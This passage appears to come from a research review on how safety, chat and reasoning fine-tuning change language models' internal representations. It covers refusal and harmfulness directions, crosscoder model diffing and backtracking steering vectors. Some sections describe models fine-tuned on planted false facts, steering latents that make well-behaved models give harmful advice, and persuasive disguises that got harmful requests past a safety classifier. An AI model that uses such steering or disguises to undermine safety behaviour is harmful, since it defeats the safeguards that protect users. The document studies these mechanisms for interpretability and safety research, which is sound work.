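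The experiment shows that the effect is spread across many neurons, so an explanation based on a few dozen cannot be right for the larger models. The four groups are not evidence of four mechanisms, because two yes-or-no properties always give four combinations. It also isn't surprising that the groups together reproduce the effect, since they include every neuron that reduced toxicity.

Several parts of the first account still hold. Value vectors again kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals, so DPO left the toxic ones in place. Toxic neurons became less active, and the reduction in toxicity came from many tiny changes that add up. But the claim that these changes work mainly by steering activations around the toxic neurons is wrong. Most of the reduction seems to come directly from the sum of small pushes against the toxicity direction.

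Another experiment supports the view that DPO needs no new representations to reduce toxicity. Yang and colleagues took the pretrained models, chose the 55% of neurons in each group that were most aligned with or against the probe, and changed their activations by 1% in the direction that reduces toxicity. Without any training, this lowered toxicity to DPO's level in Llama and below DPO's level in the other three models. The match with DPO was imperfect, because the outputs overlapped somewhat less with real Wikipedia text than the DPO models' outputs did.

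Both studies treat toxicity as one direction, which is probably too simple. When Yang and colleagues split GPT-2's toxicity into three directions, many neurons were toxic along one and anti-toxic along another. Hate speech and swearing, for instance, may not share a representation, and the group a neuron is assigned to could depend on which of them the researcher measures.

### How safety training changes the weights

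Toxicity depends mostly on the words a model chooses. To refuse dangerous requests, a model also has to distinguish them from harmless ones, and a single word is often not enough to do that. For example, "design a bomb" is dangerous, but "design a bicycle" and "describe the history of bombs" are not.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, created an artificial language in which each input comb

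ined a task with a string from a grammar, and only the combination determined whether the input was unsafe. The task plays the role of "design", and the string plays the role of "bomb" or "bicycle". They pretrained small transformers on the language, taught them to carry out the tasks, and then trained them to answer unsafe inputs with a special "null" token. For this last step, they compared supervised training, DPO and unlearning, which directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answer.

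After safety training, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed two clusters. The researchers measured this with the difference between two distances:

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu_{\text{safe}}\rVert$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the model's activation for an input, and each μ is the average activation for one type of input. If an input lies 5 units from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe average, τ is 3. τ was positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, especially in the later layers. DPO and unlearning separated the safe and unsafe clusters more than supervised training did. The unsafe cluster also became elongated. By one measure, a single direction accounted for about 62% of its spread, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

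Jain and colleagues traced the clusters to the change in the weights, Δ*W*, the weight matrix after safety training minus the one before. They found that its outputs lie mostly in directions that the old matrix hardly ever produced, and that it responds strongly to unsafe inputs but barely to safe ones.

As an invented example, suppose the old matrix turns an input (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, *b*, 0), so the third entry of its output is always zero. Safety training adds to it a matrix that turns (*a*, *b*) into (0, 0, *b*), where *b* is large only for unsafe inputs. A safe input (3, 0) still gives (3, 0, 0). An unsafe input (3, 2) now gives (3, 2, 2) instead of (3, 2, 0), and later layers can use the third entry to trigger a refusal.

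They also scaled Δ*W* from zero to its full size, which mainly changed how the model handled unsafe inputs. Scaling it beyond full size made supervised models harder to trick into unsafe answers while maintaining their performance on safe inputs. This is better evidence than the geometry alone because it shows that the weight change controls the behaviour.

Safety training writes to directions the old matrix did not use, but these may only carry old information to a new place, as with the intruder dimensions that LoRA produces. New output directions are therefore not enough to show that training created a new representation. In the invented example, the number *b* was already present before training.

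For the artificial language, it is more plausible than this suggests that safety training created a new representation. The label "unsafe" seems to have had no effect on what the models had to predict before safety training, so representing unsafe combinations as a category would have helped them little. They had already learned the tasks and the strings, and safety training must have taught them which combinations to reject. A real base model is different because its training text contains many discussions of what is dangerous. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters when they compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions, but that comparison reflects all of the chat versions' fine-tuning, not only their safety training.

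### Recognising harm and refusing

A cluster of unsafe inputs could mean that the model recognises these requests as harmful, that it is about to refuse them, or both. In most prompts the two occur together, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by using a model's mistakes. They collected harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, as well as requests of both kinds that it handled correctly.

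Zhao and colleagues looked at the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, the requests that the model handled wrongly clustered by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the same request lay closer to the requests that the model answered. The activations seem to separate harmful from harmless requests first and, a few tokens later, to reflect whether the model will answer.

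They computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these clusters. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. But adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the model refuse, so the low similarity alone does not show that the directions have different roles.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether requests could cause harm. One prompt mentioned a user who wants to make a cake and told the model to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. Zhao and colleagues take this as causal evidence that only the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the request.

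The unchanged "No" is weak evidence on its own, because a refusal direction might also promote that word. A reader raised this point in a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, and one of the researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. The direction may promote words of refusal without representing the idea of declining to help. A second version of the test fits this reading. The model normally answered "Certainly" when asked about a user who wants to make a bomb. When Zhao and colleagues added the refusal direction, it switched to "No", which in this context means that making a bomb could not cause harm. A direction that represented harmfulness should have had the opposite effect.

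The result has not held up equally well in every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found in a similar test that steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that matched steering strength and used random directions for comparison.

Other findings also suggest that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Harmfulness directions differed somewhat between types of risk, and refusal directions differed less. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models in a way that reversed their refusals, the internal separation of harmful from harmless requests hardly changed. They could also use this separation to detect harmful requests. On harmful requests disguised by persuasive arguments, a classifier based on Qwen 2's activations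 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe text.

This suggests that models learn to recognise harm during pretraining and that safety training connects this recognition to refusal. But Zhao and colleagues studied only fine-tuned models, so their experiments cannot show where the recognition came from.

### Where harm recognition comes from

Olmo 3 7B is an open model with released checkpoints from throughout its training, so researchers can look for harmfulness directions at different stages. In the exploratory report *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace computed these directions at 39 checkpoints and showed that such a search can easily mislead.

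Even near the start of pretraining, when the network was close to random, a harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of about 0.9. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The network had not yet learned to represent harm, so the direction must have picked up differences in vocabulary. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, scores near the start of pretraining dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, and scores rose unevenly as training continued. A high probe score in a base model is therefore poor evidence that the model recognises harm.

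Steering is a better test. When the researchers added directions from late in pretraining to the finished Instruct model, its behavior changed modestly in the expected way. Directions from any checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning worked much better. These results are consistent with fine-tuning keeping a pretrained representation of harm but changing it considerably. However, the researchers measured how often the model refused, so a more effective direction may simply have contained more of the refusal signal.

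Reblitz-Richardson tracked a broader set of moral representations, directions that separate moral from neutral text, through the same model's training. They reached nearly their final form during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a cosine similarity of 0.757 with the base model's directions, and preference optimisation and reinforcement learning did not rotate them further.

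He then asked how much refusal depends on these representations. Using pairs of matched requests, he copied only the part of the activations that lay within the moral directions from one request to the other, and compared the effect with that of copying everything. The partial copy had 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgements but 24% on refusal, which is no more than a single harmfulness direction achieved. Refusal in Olmo thus appears to depend on a narrow signal of harm and only a little on the model's wider moral knowledge. With only 42 pairs, though, the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero.

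In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the restricted copy had 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% on judgement, so refusal drew on broad moral content. Qwen 2.5 7B fell in between. Two models can refuse the same requests based on different information, even if both acquired that information in pretraining.

### Refusal in base models

Base models sometimes refuse requests too. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave several base models harmful requests formatted as a conversation with an assistant. The base models refused 48% of these requests, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a direction from the chat model's activations could also produce refusals in the base model. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat fine-tuning reinforced an existing mechanism in these two models.

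Recent base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, which are all over the web. LLaMA 1 7B could not have, because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT, and the evidence from that model pointed against this explanation. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers accepted that little is known about the data behind Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5. He added that Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data also predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests, though it often produced nonsense. Some tendency to refuse may therefore come from ordinary text about assistants, while the higher rates in newer base models could partly reflect fine-tuned models' outputs in the training data.

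Du and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict those of Kissane and colleagues. Adding the base model's refusal direction to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made it refuse only 8% of harmless requests, and the base and Instruct directions had a very low cosine similarity. The base direction also transferred poorly in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models in which Kissane and colleagues saw reinforcement.

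The two results are compatible because one tests transfer from the chat model to the base model and the other tests the reverse. If the chat model's direction causes refusals in the base model, then the base model's later layers can already turn that direction into a refusal, even if the base model makes little use of it on its own. The Llama 3.1 base model had its own working refusal direction, and adding it raised that model's refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Fine-tuning seems to have moved refusal to a different direction, which the base model's later layers could in many cases already turn into a refusal.

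Reblitz-Richardson's measurements in Olmo also suggest that fine-tuning largely built the refusal direction. Its cosine similarity with the base model's counterpart was 0.155. Matched random directions nearly always stayed below 0.07, so the base model had a real but weak precursor. Directions computed from different halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise does not explain the low similarity. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the precursor became more stable, but its similarity to the final direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so it was not gradually turning into that direction. For comparison, the moral directions kept a similarity of 0.757 across fine-tuning.

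Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal suggests another explanation for the low similarity. Researchers usually compute a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. In a chat model, which refuses nearly all harmful requests, this direction can mostly reflect refusal. In a base model that refuses one harmful request in five, as Llama 3.1 8B did in Du and colleagues' test, it may mostly reflect harmfulness. A low similarity between the two directions would then show that harmfulness and refusal are different, but provide little evidence about whether the base model had a refusal direction.

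Evidence from learned dictionaries points towards more reuse. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reconstructed the refusal direction of Gemma's chat model using dictionaries of directions learned from the base model. The reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, which rose to 0.98 after the dictionaries were trained further on chat data. This means the base dictionaries could capture about 74% of the direction's squared length, and the updated ones about 96%. But a large dictionary can approximate many directions by combining its entries, so the refusal direction could still be new if the base model never used that combination as a unit.

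### Reused, reconnected or new

DPO's reduction of toxicity is the clearest case of reweighting so far. The value vectors barely change, their effect on the output stays the same, and training only changes how active they are. Yang and colleagues' corrections strengthen this conclusion by extending it from a few toxic neurons to hundreds of thousands of neurons with small effects. Neither study searched the trained models for new features, but the experiments on pretrained activations leave little for such features to explain.

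Safety training in Jain and colleagues' artificial language is better described as creating a new representation from existing ones. The models already represented the tasks and the strings, but they had to learn a distinction between combinations of the two that had not mattered before. In Llama, the same kind of weight change could be recruitment, with Δ*W* sending existing information about danger to a place where it can trigger a refusal.

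The link between recognising harm and refusing is the best candidate for recruitment. A fine-tuned model refuses when an experimenter strengthens its representation of harm, and directions from late pretraining have some of the same effect. Recruitment also requires that the same direction had no such effect in the base model, but in the Llama 3.1 base model, the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests already produced many refusals. If that direction mainly represents harm, pretraining had connected it to refusal to some extent, and fine-tuning strengthened the connection.

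The refusal direction looks largely new in Olmo, but in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism, which is closer to reweighting. Part of this disagreement may come from differences in the base models' pretraining data, and part from how researchers compute the direction. The direction also looks more like an instruction to refuse than a description of the request, although steering cannot establish that. A better comparison would use equally harmful requests, some that the base model refuses and some that it answers. The difference in activations between the two groups would give a base refusal direction that is much less confounded with harmfulness.

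## Looking for features that exist only in the fine-tuned model

Researchers studying circuits can overlook a new feature inside a familiar component, and a refusal direction covers only one behaviour. Since 2024, researchers have also tried a broader search, a form of model diffing. They break the activations of both models into tens of thousands of features and look for any that only the fine-tuned model has. At first, they found thousands of features that chat training seemed to add to a small model, but most of these turned out to be artefacts of the method.

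### One dictionary for two models

The search builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives the usual form, here with *h* for the model's activations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

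The encoder turns *h* into a long list *f* with one number per dictionary entry, and training keeps most of these numbers at zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the active entries to get $\tilde{h}$, an approximation of *h*. Researchers call each entry a latent. The autoencoder learns these latents, and they may not match features that the model itself uses.

Training one autoencoder on each model and comparing the two dictionaries would be unreliable, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn very different features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed learning a single dictionary for both models. Their crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same text *x* and computes one activation $f_j(x)$ for each latent *j*. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model:

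$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a concept exists only in the chat model, the crosscoder has no use for its base decoder vector, whose length should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

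Researchers usually call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore still have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

Lindsey and colleagues called their model comparisons very preliminary and said they could not make sense of many of the features. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reported that features exclusive to one model tended to fire often and for several unrelated reasons. This would not be expected if each feature represented a concept learned during fine-tuning.

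### Why an old feature can look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced much of the problem to the crosscoder's training loss. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer, using a dictionary of 73,728 latents. The standard loss adds up the reconstruction errors for the two models and an L1 penalty, which keeps the latents sparse:

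$$\mu \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

This penalty can make an old feature look new in two ways. Minder and colleagues call the first complete shrinkage. As an invented example, suppose a concept adds 1 unit to the base model's activations along some direction and 4 units to the chat model's along the same direction. A latent fires at strength 1 whenever the concept occurs, and its decoder vectors have lengths *b* and *c*. With squared errors and μ = 2, the loss is

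$$(1-b)^2 + (4-c)^2 + 2(b+c)$$

The accurate lengths, *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, give a loss of 10. The crosscoder can reduce its loss to the minimum of 8 by setting *b* to 0 and *c* to 3. Δ is then 1, the score of a chat-only latent, even though the base model had the concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength. The accurate lengths would have given a Δ of 0.875, which is below the cut-off.

The second way is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder learns two latents for one concept, one base-only and the other chat-only. If both decoder vectors have length 1, a single shared latent adds a penalty of 1 + 1, and two separate latents add 1 each. The loss is the same either way, so training does not favour the shared latent.

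Decoupling occurs in practice. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs mostly fired in different contexts, and they suggest that the two models encode some concepts in the same way but use them on different occasions. The representation of such a concept already existed in the base model, even though the crosscoder labels one of its latents chat-only.

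### Testing the labels

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling. They take a latent's chat decoder vector and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second to get a ratio ν. A ratio near 0 means the latent helps explain only the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both. In the example above, the chat vector has length 3, so β is 1/3 for the base model and 4/3 for the chat model, and ν is 0.25. The test recovers the true ratio even though the crosscoder had set the base vector to zero.

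The researchers also compute the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the missed part, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where another latent supplies it. The researchers call a latent chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the missed part and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The latent in the example doesn't qualify because its ratio for the missed part is at least 0.2.

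They then trained a second crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. For a batch of *n* inputs, it keeps the 100 × *n* strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize vector length, so the crosscoder can keep a short base vector. A decoupled pair uses two of the kept activations where a shared latent would use one.

The table compares the two crosscoders on five pairs of models. A latent is "false" if the crosscoder labels it as exclusive to the fine-tuned model but its ratio is above 0.6.

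| Models compared | L1: labelled exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

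The number of latents that pass depends heavily on the threshold. If both ratios have to be below 0.2, only 13 of the 3,176 L1 latents in Gemma pass, compared with 301 of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. At a threshold of 0.6, 982 L1 latents and 2,035 BatchTopK latents pass, though even the larger number is less than 3% of the dictionary. BatchTopK labels far fewer latents as chat-only than L1 does, but finds more that really are specific to the chat model.

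BatchTopK has the opposite bias, toward shared latents. It selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one, so it may leave out some real differences between the models. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased and the number of chat-specific latents did not.

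### What the surviving latents respond to

Most of the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma are easy to interpret, and many concern an assistant answering a user. One responds to personal questions, with an activation that reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Another reaches 48 when a user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and stays at zero when the user says it is in Paris. Others respond to jokes, to requests for a summary or a rewrite, to the length of answer the user wants, and to questions that leave out necessary information. Several distinguish reasons for refusing.

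About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A base model probably has little use for these markers, so it makes sense that fine-tuning would add features for them.

The surviving latents vary in how absent they are from the base model. A latent that fires after the model has refused has a reconstruction ratio of 0.06, but the latents for false statements and personal questions have ratios of 0.33 and 0.43. The base model seems to have already represented much of what these last two latents detect.

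### How much chat behaviour they carry

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect what the chat model writes. They took the base model's middle-layer activations, added the chat contributions of chosen latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence, or how far this hybrid's next-token predictions were from the chat model's. With no latents added, the divergence shows the full effect of the differences between the two models' earlier layers.

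Replacing every latent's base contribution with its chat contribution closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% at the start of a response (tokens 2 to 10), where base and chat models differ most. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did equally well. To test the more chat-specific latents, the researchers split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ in half. The top half closed 50% of the gap at the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the other, as one would expect if the labels were mostly artefacts.

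The top half contains 1,588 latents, most of which fall short of the chat-only cut-off, so these figures don't show that the 134 chat-only latents carry half of the chat behaviour. Copying the chat model's activations at the template tokens alone did at least as well. Over whole responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction closed slightly less of the gap than the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct, which means much of what distinguishes the chat model was not in the dictionary. Because the later layers always came from the chat model, the test can't show whether the base model could have used these latents.

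### Later comparisons

Three of the same researchers soon questioned whether crosscoders were the right tool. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the base and chat models' activations. It found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder and closed 88% of the gap over whole responses, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The autoencoder's latents with ratios below 0.3 closed over 40% of the gap alone, while the crosscoder's latents in that range closed 10 to 20%.

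This raises the estimate of how many features distinguish a chat model from its base, but is less informative about how many are new. If an old feature has strength 1 in the base model and 5 in the chat model, the difference between the models contains 4 units of it, and the ratio of its base strength to its chat strength is 0.2, which is low enough for the feature to count as chat-specific.

Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a single topic or quirk, gives a clearer view because the researchers know what they taught the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 such models, including some trained on false facts about baking and one trained to love cats. They ran each model and its starting version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of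 the first five tokens. When they added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, it produced text much like the training data. An AI agent with access to these results and five chances to question the models identified the general topic of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 chances but no access to the results.

The trace looks like a concept that the model represents regardless of the input. One model's training examples were all about baking, for instance, so it could lower its loss by always representing baking. When the researchers reset the activations along this direction to the starting model's values, predictions of the training data got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of them, which suggests overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed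 most of the trace, though in some models it also weakened the false belief. Chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no such trace, so narrowly trained models are a poor guide to how much chat training changes a model.

These traces could appear without any new features, since a constantly active concept may be an old one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) looked for new features more directly. Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes because small, rare differences hardly affect the reconstruction error. The medical and Qwen comparisons may therefore have found no exclusive latents partly because the method was not sensitive enough. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences and adds a loss term for predicting them. It found latents that affected the trained behaviour in all ten models tested, while the best ordinary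 crosscoder did so in six. When the researchers compared a model with an identical copy of itself, every such latent's relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method does not seem to produce false differences.

Kassem and colleagues then added the latents to the models from before the narrow training. One of these models correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim once the latent was added. Other latents made well-behaved models give harmful advice. The researchers conclude that the harmful-advice direction was an ability already present but normally inactive. This is closer to reweighting than to creation, since the direction could already produce harmful advice before training made the model activate it. The latent from the cat-loving model, however, produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats when added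 to the starting model, so the specific preference for cats may depend on something else that training changed.

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Jake Ward and colleagues (2026) learned a dictionary of the changes in what a reasoning model's feed-forward blocks compute after fine-tuning. A language model sorted the entries by type. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and only 9% related to reasoning itself. Each entry marks a change in computation, but Hu and colleagues point out that they cannot tell from this whether the representations behind it were already in the base model.

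Taken together, the later work raises the number of detectable differences and lowers the share that anyone can confidently call new representations.

### New relative to a dictionary

Latent scaling has a blind spot that matters for the whole search. It considers only the inputs on which a latent fires. Minder and colleagues show this with a simplified case, in which a concept is either absent from a model's activations or present at strength α. Then

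$$\beta = \alpha \cdot P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent active})$$

Suppose a base model has a direction for false statements that is active in fact-checking articles, and fine-tuning makes the same direction active when a user gets something wrong. The crosscoder may learn a separate latent for these new cases. The direction is inactive in the base model on those inputs, so the probability is 0 and the latent passes the test perfectly, even though the base model already had the direction. Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that they can't distinguish a new latent from an existing one that now fires on different inputs.

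A dictionary can also combine old directions into a single latent. In an invented example with two-dimensional activations, a base model represents questions about feelings along (1, 0) and messages addressed to an assistant along (0, 1). After fine-tuning, "When were you scared?" activates both, giving (5, 5). A crosscoder trained to use few active latents can represent this with one latent along (1, 1) instead of two. If the base model's activations for the same question are (1, 0), the ratio is 0.1, and the latent looks chat-specific even though the chat model is only using two old directions together. Whether that counts as a new representation depends on whether later layers respond to the combination as a unit, which the dictionary does not show.

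The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on its training text. One trained on chat data may learn latents that one trained on web pages would not, even if the model is the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes retraining a base model's autoencoder in stages, changing the data and the model separately, so that researchers can tell which latents changed because of the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns more generally that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

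A chat-only latent is new relative to a particular dictionary, which has its own size, sparsity rule, layer and training text. Finding one is good evidence that the two models' activations differ consistently on some inputs. To show that fine-tuning created the representation, researchers would also have to look for the same direction in the base model on other kinds of text and steer the base model with it, as Kassem and colleagues did.

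## Reasoning training: reuse of base-model directions and new abilities

Developers teach language models to reason at length mainly through distillation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses automatic checks to determine the reward. Evidence suggests that reinforcement learning relies more than distillation on what the base model already had, though researchers disagree about whether it can also add abilities.

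### A direction that precedes backtracking

The clearest case of reuse concerns backtracking, and it comes from a distilled model. Jake Ward and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. They had it answer 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. Then they ran the same text through both the base model and the distilled model, recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32, and computed one vector from each model:

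$$v = \text{MeanAct}(D_+) - \text{MeanAct}(D)$$

$D_+$ contains token positions shortly before the model backtracks, $D$ contains positions from the reasoning text in general, and MeanAct is the average activation over a set of positions. The subtraction removes what all the reasoning text has in common.

The best steering vectors came from a window 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began. Suppose the model writes "So the total number of apples in the two baskets is 12. Wait, I forgot the third basket." The window covers roughly "the total number of apples in", before the text shows any change of mind. This makes it more likely that the vector captures something that leads to backtracking, and not just the word "wait".

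The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as effectively as the distilled model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is close to the similarity between Olmo's moral directions before and after fine-tuning and far higher than that between its refusal directions. Some similarity is expected because both vectors come from the same text, so the steering result is better evidence that the two models share a representation.

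Jake Ward and colleagues compared the backtracking vector with five other interventions on the distilled model. They added the average activation, added random noise, amplified the existing activations, and steered with two other vectors, one from sentences that set up a problem and one from sentences that made a deduction. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than the others. Noise did make the model write "Wait" more often while its text stayed coherent, but the researchers don't explain why.

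Multiplying a vector by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores shows which words it promotes directly. The base model's layer-10 vector did not directly promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking. The layer-10 direction therefore seems to represent something more abstract, perhaps that the reasoning is going wrong, but nobody has identified what.

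The direction is only part of the mechanism behind backtracking. It is active in much of the model's reasoning, often where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Jake Ward and colleagues suspect that the model combines several such signals. They tested only one reasoning model.

### Whether the base model has a weaker version of the same link

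This is recruitment, because an old direction has a new effect. But the base model might already use the direction to reconsider its answers, just too weakly for the effect to show. In that case, fine-tuning would have strengthened an old connection instead of making a new one.

The experiment could easily have missed a weak effect because it measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm". A base model that wrote "Actually, that's wrong" would have scored zero. The count is rough even for the distilled model. At the strongest steering, GPT-4o judged only 48% of the flagged sentences to be backtracking, although the researchers judged about 83% to be so when they read them. A more sensitive test would measure whether the vector makes the base model more likely to start a correction in any wording.

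Later work on the same two models makes it less likely that the connection is merely weak. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to make Llama 3.1 8B choose the tokens that the distilled model would choose. If the base model had weak but working links from such directions to better reasoning, this training should have been able to exploit them. Yet accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, rose only from 32.3% to 33.1%, compared with 94.0% for the distilled model. Accuracy fell slightly on two other sets of maths problems.

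This doesn't rule out a weak link, because the base model might have backtracked more without solving more problems. Still, recruitment fits the two results better. Distillation also strongly encouraged the new link, because the model had to imitate R1's text, which is full of explicit corrections. A model that learns from its own solutions has no such text to copy, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

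### Learning when to reason

Venhoff and colleagues compared nine pairs of base and reasoning models to find out what distillation and reinforcement learning each add. Four of the reasoning models were distilled from R1, and four came from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), which applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with both methods.

For each reasoning model, they averaged the activations over each sentence it wrote and trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages, with a dictionary of usually 5 to 15 entries. Each entry stood for a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. These small autoencoders were more stable across retrainings than large ones usually are. In a test with five retrainings, 93% of entries matched between two runs on average.

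They then trained one steering vector in the base model for each type of step and built a hybrid. The base model writes the answer, and the reasoning model reads along. Whenever the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine which type of step is due, and the corresponding vector steers the base model. The measure of success is how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closes:

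$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

On GSM8K, for example, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 71.5%, the hybrid 90.7% and the ORZ model 93.4%. The hybrid therefore closed 19.2 points, or 88%, of the 21.9-point gap between the base model and the ORZ model.

Across three sets of maths problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the ORZ models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, which matches the average in their results if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models that started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and reached similar accuracy. The table gives their results on MATH500.

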